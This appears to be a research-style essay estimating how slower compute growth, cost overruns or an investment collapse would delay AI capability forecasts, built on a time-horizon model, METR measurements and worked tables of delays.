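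These results count against a strong version of the hypothesis, in which spending billions on hardware soon makes everyone's AI forecasts too early. They are much weaker evidence against a version in which this effect appears later. Apart from Simon's and Michie's, every result in the table concerns the ten years since 2016, and most of the forecasts looked only one to four years ahead. Many of the 2016 and 2022 milestones are still open, and these are disproportionately the ones that are hard for AI, so the final count will probably include more forecasts that were too early than the current one.

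Expanding AI's hardware was also unusually easy in those ten years, because AI started from a small base and could take chips, power and money from other uses. In 1967, during the boom in reactor orders, the cautious nuclear forecast of 1962 looked far too low, but the 1967 forecast for 1980 turned out to be almost three times too high.

AI forecasters may now be making the same adjustment. In a single year, researchers cut 13 years from their forecast of when machines will be able to do everything. After the Riemann proof, the chance on betting markets that somebody would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week. Mowshowitz, who expects very fast progress, called that rise an overreaction.

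## How many years should physical limits add to an AI timeline?

AI forecasters haven't yet faced a lasting slowdown in compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues built their model of AI time horizons to estimate how many years one would add to a timeline, which depends on how closely AI's abilities follow compute.

### The model step by step

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures an AI's time horizon by giving it more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fitting a curve that relates its chance of success to how long each task takes a human expert. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the AI a 50% chance of success.

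Whitfill and colleagues assume that this time horizon, *Y*, depends on training compute, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, *A*:

Y = F(A × C)

If *A* doubles, developers need only half as much training compute to reach the same time horizon.

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute of their own, *E*:

yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here *λ* is how much extra experiments help, and *β* is how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* makes the growth rate of *A* proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. Progress speeds up when experiments multiply fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and slows down otherwise, so the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ/β* times the growth rate of *E*. While compute grows as fast as it has, half of this adjustment takes only months.

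If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, it follows that:

growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

The new symbol, *ε*, is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Time horizons and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so *ε* must have been roughly constant. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it will stay constant, which lets them project time horizons from any projection of compute.

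They estimate that *ε* is about 0.454 and cite an earlier estimate of about 0.95 for *λ/β* at OpenAI. Multiplying 0.454 by 1 + 0.95 gives an exponent of 0.89, so doubling compute would raise the time horizon by about 85%. This roughly matches OpenAI's record, in which compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate.

Growth rates in the model are logarithmic, so halving a rate of fourfold a year gives twofold a year. Two years of doubling achieve as much as one year of quadrupling.

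### Thirty data points and a seven-year delay

The model implies that a chart of time horizon against training compute, with both on logarithmic scales, should show a straight line for each family of AI models that share the same algorithms, and that all the lines should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with 30 data points from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They measured Llama's time horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's from benchmark scores.

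Once each combination of family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. The largest models may have leveled off partly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same text, which was too little for the biggest ones. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 95%. That is a good fit, but two model families are a small sample, and many other theoretical models would also predict a straight line.

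The forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 projections of its spending on compute up to 2030 and assumes that growth continues at the 2029–30 rate afterwards. On this path, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute had kept to its trend. At 80% reliability, it would reach that horizon seven years later than on the trend.

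The delay is longer at 80% reliability because AI reaches any given time horizon later at that level, so more of the remaining progress has to happen after compute growth has slowed. Delays are longer for longer tasks for the same reason.

Two appendices test the assumptions. One adds human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI have grown 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth would then still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%, instead of 50%. The other treats the slight leveling off in the test as real, which raises the delay to a one-week time horizon from two years to seven.

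### One year later

Compute has so far grown about as fast as the model needed. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The capacity added each year is now growing only 2.5-fold a year, so growth in the total should slow toward that rate even if nothing else slows it. OpenAI's projected slowdown in 2028 can't be checked yet.

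Time horizons have grown much faster than expected. Whitfill and colleagues started from a doubling time of seven months, based on data up to early 2025. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 6.5 months over its whole record, but 4.3 months since 2023. METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these show a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

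Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a forecast in January that shows how surprising this was. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) explains that the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours, which is about a working week.

A working month is a little over four working weeks, so going from a one-week time horizon to a one-month horizon takes about two more doublings. If the 3.6-month pace continues, AI would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins. By the start of 2028, the horizon would be about three months. The model's best-known result, the delay from 2029 to 2033, is therefore probably out of date, although a slowdown in 2028 could still delay AI's ability to do longer tasks.

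The faster trend also conflicts with the model. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, which at a ratio of 0.89 implies that time horizons should have doubled every 6.8 months. They have doubled almost twice as fast, so something other than compute has contributed, or the ratio has changed.

One likely cause is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. A change in training methods may give a one-time boost, after which progress could go back to following compute.

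Measurement error is a less convincing explanation for the speed-up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress at the recent pace.

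Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor isn't equally hard at every length, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This weakens the idea of a constant *ε*, but it can't explain the progress in 2026, which started from a time horizon of about five hours.

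### Can AI speed up its own research without more hardware?

AI itself may also be speeding up research, which Whitfill and colleagues' model leaves out. People disagree about how much AI could speed up research with a fixed number of chips.

Skeptics argue that researchers have to run experiments to learn what works. A million AI researchers could design better experiments and waste less compute, but once they were using the chips as well as possible, adding more researchers would achieve little. New ideas would keep getting harder to find, so progress would slow again.

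Economists have a formula for this kind of bottleneck, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies to AI research:

speed of progress = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*K* is compute and *L* is the amount of thinking, by people or AI. Both start at 1, so the speed also starts at 1. The number *ρ* measures how well thinking can replace compute. If *ρ* is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as *L* grows, and the speed approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ), however many AI researchers there are.

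| ρ | Maximum speed with compute fixed |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | about 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | about 1,000 times |
| 0 | no maximum |

Epoch AI used a figure of about −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing, to argue that any acceleration would soon fade. Estimates for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck in AI research. The economic studies mostly cover cases where the ratio of labor to capital changed about twofold, but AI could multiply the amount of thinking by many thousands. The studies also measure the effect of adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every employee were as good as the best one.

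More efficient algorithms also allow more experiments on the same chips. Over the past decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so fewer experiments could be run at close to the size of the largest models. Algorithmic progress didn't slow down, which is evidence against the objection that only experiments of that size are informative.

This is a strong reply, but Gundlach and colleagues' work on the origins of algorithmic progress weakens it. If much of the past gain came from two inventions whose benefits grew with scale, bigger budgets may have hidden a slowdown in new ideas.

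Forethought estimates that *ρ* is between −0.2 and 0. It gives a 10 to 40% chance of a "software intelligence explosion", which it defines as effective training compute increasing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. The wide range seems right, because nobody has measured *ρ* for AI research.

A much smaller effect could offset part of a slowdown in compute growth. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithms contribute about half of the growth in time horizons. If compute growth fell from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, AI would have to make algorithms improve about 4.5 times as fast as the remaining compute growth would allow, just to keep time horizons growing at the old rate. Its contribution would also have to keep rising as ideas got harder to find.

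The latest evidence suggests a smaller speed-up than that. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR found AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. But outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

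AI also remains weaker at the kind of judgment that would make some experiments unnecessary. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. But Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

### Why a nuclear overrun doesn't apply to a date

Cost overruns provide another way to estimate a delay. In reference-class forecasting, a planner finds out how far similar finished projects missed their estimates and adjusts the new estimate by a typical miss. This avoids relying on the details of the new project, which planners tend to be optimistic about.

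If a utility expects a pressurized-water reactor to cost $10 billion, for example, the median overrun of 47% raises the estimate to $14.7 billion.

The 120% average overrun for nuclear power is a percentage of a cost, so it doesn't convert directly into a delay for an AI timeline. It doesn't justify changing a forecast that a certain ability will arrive in ten years, at the end of 2036, to 22 years, at the end of 2048. Most of those ten years aren't spent building any one thing. Developers start new data centers all the time, and while they wait, they buy better chips for the old ones and improve their algorithms.

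Using schedule overruns instead of cost overruns doesn't solve the problem. American reactors took almost twice as long as planned, but a data center that takes four years instead of two is late by two years, whether the forecast is for 2030 or 2060. The closest reference class for a forecast of when AI will gain an ability is earlier forecasts of AI abilities, and in the past decade some of those have been too early and others too late.

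Reference-class forecasting is still useful for the next data center or chip factory. The error it finds affects the AI timeline only by changing how much compute is available.

### A late building, an expensive one and a lasting slowdown

The calculations below assume, like Whitfill and colleagues, that abilities follow compute.

If every data center opens four months late, every ability that depends on compute also arrives about four months late.

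Suppose instead that computing costs 120% more than planned and developers can't increase their budgets. They get 1/2.2, or about 45%, of the compute they expected. If compute still grows 2.5-fold a year, the time needed to catch up is:

ln 2.2 ÷ ln 2.5 = 0.79 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 0.9 years

The same formula works for any one-time shortfall.

| One-time setback | Compute as share of plan | Delay |
|---|---|---|
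| Every site opens four months late | 74% | 4 months |
| Computing costs 38% more | 72% | 4 months |
| Computing costs 120% more | 45% | 10 months |
| Computing costs 207% more, like US reactors | 33% | 15 months |
| Developers get a tenth of the planned compute | 10% | 30 months |

The most relevant row for AI is the 38% one, for a data center whose building overruns like a nuclear plant. Even the tenfold shortfall would add only two and a half years to the timeline if growth then continued at the old rate.

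*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) provides a rough check on the formula. Larsen and Dean propose limiting the share of compute that AI companies may spend on making AI more capable. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute this way, and a 15% cap would cut that by about three-quarters but let the remainder grow as the company does. They estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. For a company whose compute grows fourfold a year, the formula gives 1.05 years. The match may be partly luck, because their estimate is rough and concerns a period when AI does much of the research.

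A lasting fall in growth is far more serious. If compute growth falls from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the growth rate falls by a factor of:

ln 3 ÷ ln 1.5 = 1.10 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 2.7

A seven-month doubling time therefore lengthens to 19 months. Five doublings, enough to go from a one-week task to one of about 32 weeks, would take 95 months instead of 35, a delay of five years.

At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the same slowdown lengthens each doubling to just under 10 months. Five doublings take 49 months instead of 18, so the delay is about two and a half years. A forecaster who uses the old trend gets both a later starting date and a longer delay.

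Nuclear power's tenfold shortfall was also a failure of growth, and one round of overruns could never have produced such a large gap.

All these results depend heavily on how much of AI's progress needs more compute. If half of the growth in time horizons would continue without more compute, slowing compute growth from threefold to 1.5-fold would lengthen the doubling time from seven months to only 10. Five doublings would then take 51 months, and the delay would shrink from five years to 16 months.

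### Allowing for a crash

Forecasters also have to allow for a possible collapse in investment. If investment halved and then stayed flat, the chips already installed would keep running and performance per dollar would still improve by about half each year. Growth in the total stock of compute would then fall from 2.5-fold to about 1.5-fold a year. In a milder slowdown, with investment growing only as fast as the big technology companies' cash flow, compute would eventually grow 1.8-fold a year.

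The table shows how each case affects two forecasts if the change begins a year from now. An earlier start is less likely because much of the money for 2027 is already committed.

| Growth of compute after the first year | A date 2 years away becomes | A date 10 years away becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 2 years | 10 years |
| 1.8-fold a year | 2.6 years | 15 years |
| 1.5-fold a year | 3.3 years | 21 years |

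Nobody knows how likely these cases are. If we assign, for illustration, 60% to continued growth, 25% to the milder slowdown and 15% to the collapse, the average delay is about four months for the near date and three years for the far one. But the average matches none of the three cases, and the most likely outcome under these weights is continued growth, with no delay.

It's better to combine the probabilities of arrival. Suppose a forecaster who assumes steady growth gives an ability a 20% chance of arriving within five years, 30% within seven and 50% within ten. In the milder slowdown, ten years bring only as much progress as about seven years of steady growth, so the chance within ten years is 30%. In the collapse they bring as much as five years, so it is 20%. The combined chance is:

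0.60 × 50% + 0.25 × 30% + 0.15 × 20% ≈ 40%

If the forecaster's original probability keeps rising at the same pace after ten years, the combined forecast reaches 50% nearly two years later than the original. The latest dates in the forecast shift later by a decade or more. Doubling the chance of a collapse to 30%, and lowering the chance of continued growth to match, would reduce the ten-year probability from 40% to 36%.

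### Near dates, far dates and wide use

Physical limits probably justify adding a few months to the forecast for an ability expected within about two years. Developers have already ordered most of the chips and started most of the buildings needed, so the main risk is that these will be late. A larger allowance would need a specific reason, such as a war that stopped chip production.

For an ability expected in the mid-2030s, adding one to three years to the median seems reasonable if the original forecast assumed that compute would keep growing at its recent pace. Forecasters who think AI will soon do most AI research should add one year or less. Those who think progress depends almost entirely on bigger training runs could reasonably add more than three. Both groups should also give late dates more probability than the original forecast did.

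Wide deployment needs a larger allowance, because running AI for everybody also takes compute. If it needs 100 times the current AI computing capacity, reaching that level would take about five years at 2.5-fold annual growth, eight at 1.8-fold and eleven at 1.5-fold. More efficient models would shorten these periods, possibly by a lot, while heavier use by each customer would lengthen them. Grid connections, local permission and customers' willingness to pay also matter much more for how widely people use AI than for whether one company can build a capable model.

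Deployment also lags behind test results for reasons unrelated to hardware. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style time-horizon estimates with data on the work that OpenAI and Google give their own AI systems. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as the time horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as at Google. According to Faisal, the real time horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

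A gap of that size is about five doublings. If both time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, real work would trail the tests by about a year and a half, and if they doubled every seven months, it would trail by about three years. Naam finds that the time horizon on real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the tests imply, which would make the lag longer. The comparison has weaknesses, since some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and Anthropic, which may be ahead, hasn't published similar data. A forecast of deployment should include some lag of this kind, but shouldn't count it as a physical limit, because it comes from the messiness of real work rather than a shortage of power.

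### Counting the same delay twice

Anyone who adds years for physical limits should first check whether the forecast already includes them. Whitfill and colleagues calculated their date of 2033 by assuming that growth in compute slows. Adding another four years for the same slowdown would give 2037, which their model does not support.

Forecasts that extend a measured trend already include ordinary overruns. Compute grew 2.5-fold a year while data centers opened months late, chip rents rose and companies abandoned some projects, so a forecaster who extends that growth needs to add time only if delays get worse. Adding up the gigawatts that companies have announced for 2028 includes none of these problems, so a forecaster who uses that total should apply the full discount.

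Investment is most likely to collapse if AI disappoints, so a forecaster who gives some probability to AI stalling in the 2030s may already have accounted for that collapse. Pushing the forecast's late dates back further for the same reason would then count one risk twice. A financial crisis unrelated to AI would be a separate risk.

Survey forecasts are the hardest to adjust for physical limits, because researchers who give a date seldom state how much compute they expect. Some have thought about power and chip supply, while others just extend recent progress. A partial adjustment is probably the best anyone can do.

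When a forecaster states a growth rate for compute, the timeline should be adjusted only for the difference between that rate and the one we expect. If the forecaster assumes twofold growth a year and we expect 1.8-fold, the remaining time should be about 18% longer. Using 2.5-fold growth as the baseline, which the forecaster never assumed, would make it 56% longer.
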